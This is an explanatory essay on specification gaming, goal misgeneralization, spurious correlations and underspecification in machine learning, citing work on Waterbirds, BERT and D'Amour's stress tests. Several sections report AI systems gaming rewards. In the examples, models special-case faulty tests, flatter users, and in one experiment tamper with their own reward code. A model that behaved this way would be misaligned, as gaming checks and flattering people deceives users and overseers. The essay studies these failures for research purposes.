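Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a similar distinction between two sources of misalignment. It counts an AI system as misaligned when its outputs cause harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that the designers would not endorse. Specification gaming results from an incorrect specification, such as a reward that encourages something the designers don't want. Goal misgeneralization can result from an underspecified goal, where several goals fit the training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An ideal learner would learn the wrong behaviour from an incorrect specification, but might learn either the right goal or a wrong one if several fit the data.

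The paper illustrates a mixture of the two with a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues. They trained AI systems in environments that offered chances for minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to change their reward function by tampering with their own code. The flawed rewards explain the flattery, since an ideal learner would have flattered too, but they don't fully explain the tampering, which the systems generalized from the milder gaming. A developer should therefore apply the ideal-learner test to each behaviour separately rather than to the model as a whole.

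In another of the paper's scenarios, a hypothetical one, a system is rewarded whenever the company deploys one of its code changes, and it learns to aim at deployment instead of good code. The paper first blames the reward, because changes with subtle defects also earn it. Later it uses the same scenario to illustrate goal misgeneralization, saying that both goals are consistent with the training information. These two explanations require different training histories. If reviewers ever let a defective change through, the system received a reward that favored the wrong goal, whereas if they caught every defect, the rewards fitted both goals equally well. Someone could tell from the logs which happened, but only if they could recognize the defects the reviewers had missed.

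The paper also divides the reasons for misalignment into incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition in the model, but acknowledges that the two may not be clearly separable. In one experiment it describes, a model's opinion of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. Raters may have favored answers that matched their own views, which would be the incorrect input. The flawed cognition is whatever part of the model infers the user's view and adjusts the answer to match it. Here the two look like earlier and later stages of one failure, so finding the flawed mechanism inside a model does not rule out a fault in its training data.

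*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws the line differently. It says goal misspecification is "often" due to under-specification, and attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data. "Limited" is ambiguous here, because data can be limited in quantity or in variety. In the video game with the coin at the end of the level, the data lacked variety, so a million more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

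### Right labels from a bad rule

Now suppose that the careless annotator, who labels by background, receives only photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Every label is correct, although the annotator would have mislabelled a cow on sand. Are the data misspecified?

The answer depends on what "unlimited examples of the same kind" means. If it means more cows on grass and camels on sand, the ideal learner cannot tell whether to classify by animal or by background, because a careful annotator would have produced the same labels. If it means anything this annotator might label, the ideal learner will eventually see cows on sand labelled "camel" and learn the background rule. The most useful verdict is that the dataset is underspecified and the labelling procedure is faulty. A developer who notices only the underspecification will collect photographs with more varied backgrounds, and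 if the same annotator labels them, the new labels will be wrong.

One real case of this kind is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which would give advice on how to rob a grocery store. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by researchers who had collected such failures, explains why the case was hard to classify. The model seemed to be competently doing something that would have earned a low reward. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so perhaps they would have rated the advice highly. InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings would have varied between raters.

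The post proposes a counterfactual criterion based on how the raters would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the failure is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise, it is specification gaming. By this criterion, the case of the annotator who happened to get everything right is specification gaming, because that annotator would have rejected the correct answer for a cow on sand. The same case is goal misgeneralization by the criterion from Shah and colleagues, which is that no feedback in training was incorrect. The counterfactual criterion is better for choosing a repair, but it requires guessing labels that nobody gave. The post predicts that both this guessing and the simpler job of analyzing the labels people did give will become harder as systems grow more complicated.

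### The "perfect labels" experiment

When a model cheats, developers often infer that a flawed reward encouraged cheating in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes one usage in which the term means undesired behaviour that scores highly on the reward function used in training. If the cheating is reward hacking in this sense, the inference must be correct, but nobody can tell whether it is from behaviour alone, because that also depends on the training reward and the intended one. Many people now use the term more loosely, for any behaviour that looks as if a flawed reward would favour it, such as taking shortcuts or hiding mistakes. A model could reward hack in this looser sense even if its training reward didn't encourage cheating.

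In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested this inference. They used coding problems that came with several test cases, one of them incorrect. One problem required a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test case expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which counted as a hack.

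The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote solutions under a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers kept only honest solutions. They drew ten attempts per problem, used a language model to identify the hacks, and then checked the results by hand, which caught two or three that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples.
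3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the reasoning before each program, but removed the prompt that encouraged hacking.

On new problems from the same source, the retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers trained on the honest solutions and kept the prompt, hacking fell. They also report that training on honest solutions with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because the ordinary training kept the prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when prompted to.

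The result varied across models. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. A plausible explanation is that the honest programs discouraged hacking, most of all in models that did a lot of it, while the accompanying reasoning encouraged it by drawing attention to the tests. The variation across models also rules out a purely "subliminal" effect, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through data with no visible connection to the trait.

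Half of the reasoning texts mentioned test cases. In 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it identified a test case as incorrect. In the example with the three numbers, the model noted that it could work around the wrong tests, then decided to write the correct program first. Such thoughts were a response to an instruction in the original prompt. Once the researchers removed that prompt, the examples taught the model to have those thoughts without being instructed to.

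The labels were perfect only for the final programs. The model also trained on the reasoning, which nobody had filtered. With unlimited examples like these, an ideal learner would write about passing the tests roughly as often as the examples did, but its programs would always be honest. The faulty data explain why the model writes about passing the tests, but not why it hacks them, since none of the examples contained hacking. The hacking must come from how the real model generalized, perhaps because it had already learned to write programs that follow from the reasoning before them.

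A reader of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* objected that the experiment did involve a distribution shift. The training and test problems came from the same source, but the researchers removed hacking responses only from the training data. Another reader suspected selection bias, with the filter mainly removing problems that invite hacking and leaving ones where the model talked about hacking but had little opportunity to do it. Sampling ten attempts per problem limits this bias. Even if the model hacked a given problem 90% of the time, it would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one honest solution in ten independent attempts.

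The experiment lacks its most informative comparison, a model trained on the honest programs alone, with the reasoning deleted. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning would be the cause, and the experiment would be a case of incomplete filtering. If hacking still rose, the result would be much more surprising, because nothing visibly wrong would remain in the data. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that checking final answers is not enough, at least in this one coding task. The researchers think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today.

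Other work supports the narrower point that the same labels can lead to different behaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the swap by having the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training it on them as if the prompt had permitted it. This reduced special-casing and flattery without correcting the flawed rewards. In preliminary experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking but never demonstrated it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Depending on the documents, this made the models hack more or less often.

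Filtering on outcomes can still work well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every hacking example from the solutions that a model first learned to imitate, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. The training reward still had a loophole that an ideal learner would have exploited, but the model did not learn to exploit it.

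## Why does a model rely on a misleading feature when its data contain counterexamples?

In the version of the cow-and-camel project with memorized exceptions, every label is correct, and 100 of the 1,000 photographs contradict the background rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a misleading feature can improve performance on data from the same distribution, so sometimes even the best predictor has to use one. Here, though, shape alone determines every label, so an ideal learner would use shape. If a real model uses the background anyway, the cause must be the way it fits its examples.

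### A model with three features

Bayat and colleagues reduce the problem to an input with three parts:

*x* = (*c*, *γs*, *ε*)

The label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background *a* is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The core feature *c* equals *y*, and the spurious feature *s* equals *a*, each with a little random variation added. Multiplying *s* by *γ*, which is 5 in the simulation, makes it larger and therefore quicker to learn. The last part, *ε*, is a list of *d* random numbers unrelated to the animal or the background, such as the exact arrangement of the clouds. These numbers differ between photographs, so a model can use them to recognize individual photographs. The background matches the animal (*a* = *y*) with probability *ρ*, which is 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing.

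A linear model gives each part a weight and adds up the results:

score = *u* × *c* + *v* × *γs* + *w* · *ε*

It answers "cow" if the score is positive. Multiplying the score by *y* gives the margin, which is positive whenever the answer is right. Ignoring the random variation in *c* and *s*, the margins are

matching background: *u* + *γv* + noise term

conflicting background: *u* − *γv* + noise term

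Suppose training starts with every weight at zero. Nine tenths of the examples push *v* up and one tenth push it down, so the first update moves *v* *γ*(2*ρ* − 1) = 5 × 0.8 = 4 times as much as *u*. The spurious feature is also five times as large, so its contribution to the score grows 20 times as fast. The model soon classifies the matching examples correctly and the exceptions wrongly. From then on, the matching examples, which it already fits, have little effect on the weights, and most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions.

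The outcome depends on the noise. Without noise, the margin of an exception is *u* − *γv*. Training can make this positive, and so fit the exception, only by making the core feature outweigh the spurious one. Once the model fits the exceptions, it classifies new animals correctly on any background.

Noise gives the model another way to fit the counterexamples. Long lists of random numbers are nearly perpendicular to one another, so adding a small multiple of one photograph's *ε* to *w* changes that photograph's score and hardly affects the others. Training can therefore correct the counterexamples one by one while *γv* stays larger than *u*. A new photograph has new noise, which contributes almost nothing to its score, so its background determines the answer.

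Training tends to favor small weights, so we can roughly estimate when memorizing is easier by comparing the sum of squared weights each solution needs to give every example a margin of 1. The core feature alone needs *u* = 1, for a total of 1. The background needs only *v* = 1/5, which contributes 0.04, but it leaves each exception with a margin of −1. The noise must raise that margin by 2, which adds 4/1,000 per exception if the squared length of each *ε* is 1,000. The total is therefore 0.44 with 100 exceptions, which is less than the core feature needs, and 1.24 with 300, which is more.

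Bayat and colleagues prove a theorem about a linear model trained on a very large sample with very weak weight decay, where the background matches the animal in more than 50.1% of training examples. The proof assumes that the core and spurious features have no random variation. Under these conditions, the model fits every training example, and its probability of labelling a new example correctly approaches 1 if there is no example-specific noise. When there is such noise, the probability that the model answers according to the background approaches 1, given two further conditions. First, the number of noise values *d* must be much larger than the logarithm of the sample size, which is meant to keep the noise of different examples nearly perpendicular. Second, *γ* must be large enough, relative to the amount of noise per matching example, for the model to learn the spurious feature faster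 than anything else.

The condition on *d* looks too weak. A linear model can memorize random labels for only about 2*d* examples, and the number of exceptions grows in proportion to the sample. If the exceptions far outnumber the noise values, the model can't memorize them all and would have to use the core feature to fit every training example. The mechanism therefore works only if *d* grows about as fast as the number of exceptions.

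The idea that training favors whichever solution requires less memorizing comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models of different sizes on 3,000 artificial examples. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of them, and the exceptions were given extra weight so that each group counted equally. The best small model, which could not fit every example, misclassified 28.5% of new examples from its worst group, while very large models misclassified about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models no longer did worse.

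Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group in the image experiments. A model that can't memorize the exceptions may get them wrong, especially if the core feature is harder to read than the perfectly clean one in the theorem.

### Waterbirds

The usual test of these ideas on photographs is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, made by pasting pictures of birds onto pictures of land or water. *SAGE* (2026) lists 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. The background rule, which classifies each bird by its background alone, is right about 95% of these images but wrong about every image in the two smallest groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, which is zero for the background rule.

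Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyze the early part of training for a simplified neural network. They prove that the spurious feature dominates at first if

spurious strength × (2 × share of matching examples − 1) > core strength

When the background matches the bird in 95% of images, it needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. When a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, was trained on Waterbirds, its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

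In the main comparison by Bayat and colleagues, ordinary training produces a model with 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% on the worst group. The model must be using the bird to some extent, since classifying by background alone would score zero on the worst group.

Memorization-aware training is meant to reduce a model's reliance on a misleading feature. The method first trains two networks on random halves of the data. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half, which it can't have memorized. While the final model trains, the method calibrates these predicted probabilities and adds their logarithms to the model's scores before computing the loss. Suppose the held-out predictions give "cow" a probability of 10% for a cow on sand and 90% for a cow on grass. The final model's own scores then have to favor "cow" by 2.2 to bring the cow on sand to even odds, while the cow on grass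 starts 2.2 ahead. Learning the background therefore does little more to reduce the loss, most of which comes from the exceptions.

This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 88.1%, with an average of 90.4%. Average accuracy appears to fall by 6.9 points from the 97.3% of ordinary training, but that figure is doubtful. In the same paper's second comparison, where models are selected without group labels, ordinary training averages only 83.5%, so the method gains 6.9 points. The averages may weight the groups differently. Each of the two smallest groups makes up 11% of the validation images. If the test set has the same mix, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy of 72.6% would limit its average to 97.0%, so an average of 97.3% would require some reweighting. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice of weighting each group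 by its share of the training set.

The loss in average accuracy is easier to judge on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. The two ordinary baselines have nearly equal average accuracy. Memorization-aware training lowers it by about 3 points but raises worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5% in one comparison and from 54.3% to 89.9% in the other.

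These gains don't prove that memorization caused the original failure, because the method also gives the exceptions more influence. Better evidence comes from estimates of how much including an image in the training data improves the model's prediction for that image. This is Feldman's measure of memorization, but calculated from predicted probabilities instead of whether the prediction is correct. Under ordinary training, the small groups had higher scores than the large ones, while under memorization-aware training the scores were lower and more even.

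### Learned but outweighed

A model that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on their own version of Waterbirds, with backgrounds that matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they tested it on birds against plain grey. A model trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

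Removing the background added no information about the bird, so a model that had not already learned the features that distinguish the species would have done no better than chance. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the model's scores for an image were close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and for the bird alone. Suppose a waterbird contributes +2 toward "waterbird" and a land background contributes −3. The total is −1 and the answer is wrong, but on a plain grey background the bird's +2 is enough to make the answer right.

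The remedy was therefore to refit only the trained network's last layer, which turns the features into an answer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks.

The result can be reconciled with the claim that memorization removes the incentive to learn the core feature. In the three-feature model, the core feature is supplied as an input, so failing to "learn" it means giving it too little weight. The last layer of a trained network is in much the same position. It receives features of the bird and of the background, and if it can fit the exceptions by memorizing them, it doesn't have to correct the weights on those features. Memorization could then explain why the background outweighs the bird even though the network has learned to recognize the bird.

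The finding may not extend to networks that have to learn the core feature from scratch. The ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned many of its bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues addressed this with images that placed a simple handwritten digit, the spurious feature, above a more complicated picture, such as a car or a truck, which was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a simple classifier could recover the core feature from the network's last features almost as well as possible. It could not when the digit matched the label in every image and the core pictures were cars and trucks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes as tenuous the assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly in the last layer.

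### Neurons that memorize the exceptions

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* looked for where a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds stores memorized exceptions. The researchers switched off up to three neurons (here, channels that each detect one pattern across the image), picking those with the largest weights or the greatest effect on the loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the small groups and by at most 2.15 in the large ones. Test accuracy in the small groups stayed fairly stable, which is expected if the neurons held information about particular training images.

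However, the network had memorized only some of the exceptions. Its accuracies before the researchers switched anything off were, in per cent:

| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 97.34 | 96.98 | 0.36 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 97.63 | 96.26 | 1.37 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.64 | 56.98 | 12.66 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 47.83 | 35.68 | 12.15 |

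On new images, the network's accuracy is 61 points lower for landbirds on water than for landbirds on land. About 50 points of that gap are already present on the training images, where the network misclassifies more than half of the landbirds on water. Memorization accounts for a gap of about 12 points between training and test accuracy, but the network can't have memorized the training images it still gets wrong.

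In the same paper, training the network to produce similar features with and without the suspect neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 16.87 points. This result is also mixed evidence about memorization, because the procedure implicitly gives more weight to hard examples.

Networks trained to convergence may memorize more. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images for which a fully trained model is unusually sensitive to small perturbations. It flagged about 70% of the images in each small group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Rebalancing the data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while rebalancing with the true group labels raised it to 85.8%. However, only 36.6% of the flagged images came from the small groups, because the large groups contain so many more images.

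### How many exceptions, and which ones?

If the background wins because exceptions are rare, making them less rare should help. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, tested this by training on a tenth of Waterbirds at a time:

| How they chose the images | Exceptions (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.0 | 52.3 |
| At random within each group | 18.8 | 63.7 |
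| Difficult images within each group | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Easy images within each group | 18.8 | 64.0 |
| To cover rare visual concepts | 18.8 | 68.6 |

Raising the share of exceptions from 4.0% to 18.8% added 11.4 points, but choosing difficult images cancelled the entire gain, even though the group sizes were the same. One possible reason is that a difficult exception has less in common with other birds of its kind, so a model learns less from it about the core feature and is more likely to memorize it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure memorization, so this remains a guess.

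The absolute number of exceptions can matter too. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the training set by 3.31 to 1, and a common way to balance the classes is to discard landbirds at random. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. Discarding landbirds this way would cut the number on water from 184 to about 56, leaving the model with fewer examples that contradict the background rule. If there are no exceptions, most methods for correcting the model's reliance on the background fail. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when training included only the two large groups.

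### One failure or two?

A model can keep relying on a spurious feature because it memorizes the training examples that contradict it. Without memorization, those examples would remain as training errors, and the model would need the core feature to correct them. In such cases, "spurious feature" and "memorization" describe the same failure. The simulation by Bayat and colleagues is a clear case, because the model switches to the core feature when there is no noise to memorize. The large models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds also fit this description. They made no training errors but misclassified at least 42.4% of the worst group on new images. A smaller model misclassified 17.7% of the worst group in training and only 26.6% on new images.

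A model can also rely on a spurious feature without memorizing the exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use this in *Just Train Twice*. They stop training a first model before it can memorize the exceptions, then train a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model had memorized everything, there would be no errors to give extra weight to. Across four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points. The ResNet-50 that got more than half of its landbirds on water wrong in training is mostly a case of this kind, with some memorization as well.

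Models can also memorize when the data contain no spurious feature, and this may be harmless or harmful. Bayat and colleagues trained models on a curve-fitting task with noisy labels, where the inputs contained only the true feature and example-specific noise. When the input noise was small, the model learned the true curve and used the input noise only to memorize the label errors, so it still predicted new points well. When the input noise was ten times larger, the model fitted the training points mostly through that noise and learned the curve only partially.

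The distinction affects what happens when a developer tries to correct a model by showing it rare examples more often. LaBonte and colleagues did this for the smaller class in CelebA and in a collection of online comments. Worst-group accuracy collapsed over long training runs. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few exceptions, which the model saw repeatedly. Stopping early with well-chosen settings appeared to reduce the damage.

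## Why can models with equal test scores behave differently in use?

In the open-choice version of the cow-and-camel project, one training run may produce a classifier that recognizes animals, and another may produce one that recognizes grass. Both score 100% on new photographs from the same source, so a developer can't use that score to choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues define this condition in terms of risk, the average loss of a function *f* on examples from the training distribution *P*:

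*R*(*f*) = average of loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) over examples (*x*, *y*) from *P*

Let *F* be the set of all functions the model can compute. Some of them form a near-optimal set:

near-optimal set = the functions *f* in *F* whose *R*(*f*) is close to the lowest possible

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. This is harmless if those models all behave alike wherever people use them. If they don't, a developer who checks only test scores can't tell which one training has returned.

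### Two unknowns, one equation

A simple epidemic model has two unknowns. The transmission rate *β* is the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, and the case counts reveal only one combination of the two:

growth rate = *β* − 1/*D*

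Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. Two of the many solutions are

*β* = 0.3, *D* = 10: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

*β* = 0.7, *D* = 2: 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

Both solutions fit the early counts equally well, including any that the modeller held back for testing. Their predictions diverge once susceptible people start to run out. At the start, each infected person infects *βD* others in total, which is 3 in the first solution and 1.4 in the second. In this model the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *βD*)/*βD*, so the first solution predicts a peak of 30% and the second predicts 4.5%.

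Outside evidence about how long patients stay infectious would settle the matter, but more counts from the exponential phase would not. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of *D*.

### Shared defects and varying defects

Structural failure and underspecification differ in whether the near-optimal set contains the intended function. In a structural failure, such as a skin-cancer classifier relying on ink marks that help predict the label, the set excludes the intended function, so every well-trained model should share the defect. In an underspecified failure, the set contains the intended function along with other functions, and identically trained models may have different defects.

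D'Amour and colleagues turned this into an experiment. They train one pipeline several times, changing only choices that should not matter, usually the random seed. After confirming that the models have nearly equal scores on the same-distribution test, they give them stress tests of three kinds:

- A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set into subgroups and scores each separately. For the cow classifier, these could be breeds.
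- A shifted evaluation scores the model on a different distribution, such as photographs from zoos.
- A contrastive evaluation alters individual inputs and checks how the answers change. Pasting the same cow onto sand should leave the label as it was.

A wide spread of stress-test scores suggests underspecification, but it could have other causes. Some of the models may be better than others overall, so the researchers check whether the same-distribution score predicts the stress-test score. The spread could also come from chance errors on a small test, so they check whether it is larger than those errors would produce.

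### The case studies

Four of their comparisons include figures for both spreads. BiT is a large image network pretrained on about 300 million images. BERT is a language model, and the version used here has 340 million parameters.

| Pipeline | Models | Same-distribution test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.11 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
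| BiT, ImageNet | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.09 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 correlation with gender statistics |
| BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | 0.26 to 0.51 correlation with gender statistics |

The BERT tests were contrastive. In the similarity task, the researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two similarity scores as the model's gender association for doctors. They then correlated these associations with the percentage of women in each US occupation. Some models' associations followed the employment statistics closely and others only loosely. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to how closely its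 associations followed the statistics, with rank correlations of 0.21 in the similarity task and 0.08 in the pronoun task.

The 100 models came from five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned 20 times. Both stages contributed to the variation, so a developer who starts from a public pretrained model inherits some arbitrary choices.

In an earlier experiment with an even wider spread, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where the model had to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

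The evidence from medical imaging is thinner. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The models' scores varied more on this test than on the ordinary one, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) doesn't easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). They also trained ten models to classify skin conditions and compared the models' accuracy within each of four skin types. Chance could explain the variation in three of the types. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence after four comparisons.

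Researchers used health records from 703,782 patients to train 15 models that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The models differed in random seed and in the type of recurrent unit, a component that carries information from one time step to the next. Their scores on a measure combining precision and recall ranged from 34.59 to 36.61. A stress test moved each patient's records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between models. When the stress test changed the decisions of two models that differed only in seed, the changes were mostly for different patients or at different times.

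Underspecification also occurs in simpler models. In a study of eye pressure, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors from genetic data. Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable in the training population, so each predictor used a different selection of them. Across the predictors, performance on other British participants was only weakly correlated with performance on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

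### How much of the spread is real?

Equally good models can get different scores on a finite test set because each happens to make mistakes on different items. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived a correction for this:

real variance between models ≈ variance of their test scores − variance that independent errors would produce

In 60,000 long training runs on CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but only 0.033 after correcting for noise from the finite test set. Picking the best seed therefore barely helped. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test set scored just 0.02 points above the average of all runs on the other half.

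The correction strengthens the case for underspecification on ImageNet. Across 1,000 runs, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary distribution and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The models really were almost equally good on ordinary images but differed on sketches. The correction can also rule out an apparent case of underspecification. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small paraphrase task, the corrected standard deviation was 2.08 points on the ordinary distribution. Some of those runs had trained badly, so they did not belong in the same near-optimal set.

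The average drop in accuracy matters as well as the spread between models. In the ResNet-50 experiment, pixelation lowered mean accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between models was 2.4. The variation between seeds shows that something was underspecified, but most of the drop was common to all 50 models. This shared drop could come from a structural conflict, a loss of information in the pixelated images, or an inductive bias that favours the same fragile features in every run.

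### Rashomon sets

Statisticians study the near-optimal set under the name "Rashomon set", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it with an explicit tolerance *ε*:

Rashomon set = all *f* in *F* with loss(*f*) ≤ lowest loss + *ε*

The tolerance depends on the application, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out, so the developer partly decides whether two models count as equally good.

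Much of this research concerns predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about individual ordinary inputs. Two binary classifiers with 90% accuracy can make mistakes on entirely different inputs, in which case they disagree on 20% of all inputs. If they were screening loan applications, one would approve and the other would reject each applicant in that 20%. The two rules in the open-choice project never disagree on ordinary photographs, so a check for predictive multiplicity would miss the difference between them.

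According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list the whole set for some simple models, such as certain decision trees. This is generally infeasible for neural networks, and retraining finds only the members that a particular procedure reaches. A small sample can still be informative if it is varied enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a few models, varied by changing both the data and the model settings, could closely approximate the disagreement within a set of about two million trees. Adding more models contributed little.

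### Searching for rival functions

Instead of hoping that random seeds will produce different functions, a developer can force training to look for them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models at once on the same data and penalize them for relying on the same features. For each model they compute the input gradient, a list of how much the model's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty for a pair of models is

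cos²(angle between their input gradients)

The penalty is 1 if the models' gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. Alone, it is too easy to satisfy, because each model can rely on a few isolated pixels that the others ignore. The researchers therefore added another penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

One experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, every picture predicted the label, but in each of four tests only one did. An ordinary model scored over 99% when the handwritten digit predicted the label and about 50%, or chance, on the other three tests. Of eight models trained to differ from one another and then fine-tuned, the best on each test scored 99.7% for digits, 90.9% for house numbers, 81.4% for clothing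 and 67.4% for vehicles. These scores are close to those of models trained specifically for each test.

The method finds candidate models but doesn't identify the intended one. Teney and colleagues used each test's labels to pick the best model for that test. Their results on detecting tumours in tissue images from new hospitals suggest that a small labelled sample may be enough to make this choice. Accuracy on 1% of the new hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

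The tissue images also show that agreement between seeds can be misleading, since seeds can agree closely even when several quite different classifiers fit the data. An earlier group had trained whole networks on these images with ten seeds and found that accuracy on new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues took one of these networks, froze its features and retrained only the final classifier. Over six seeds, ordinary training averaged 68.4% accuracy on the new hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then trained 12 classifiers to differ from one another on the same frozen features. The accuracies of these classifiers spread well above and below 68.4%, and the best classifier in each run averaged 81.6%.

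### Language models

Recent replications on language models give mixed results. The speech-recognition experiment by Ginjala and colleagues follows the original protocol most closely. Six runs with different seeds had nearly equal error rates on audiobooks but very different ones on Common Voice. All six started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them mainly through data order and dropout. With dropout switched off, at least 78% of the variation remained on the measures they tested. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern over three seeds as the original 2-billion-parameter model, with error rates spanning 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

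The variation affected some speakers more than others. In another collection, the models did worst on Black speakers, and their error rate for this group varied by up to 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual confidence interval for a single model, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings instead of 460 reduced the effect of the seed on most measures, but the variation had grown between 100 and 460 hours.

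Safety can depend on the seed too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned language models five times on each of several datasets. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion parameters scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. The size of the increase varied, but fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case.

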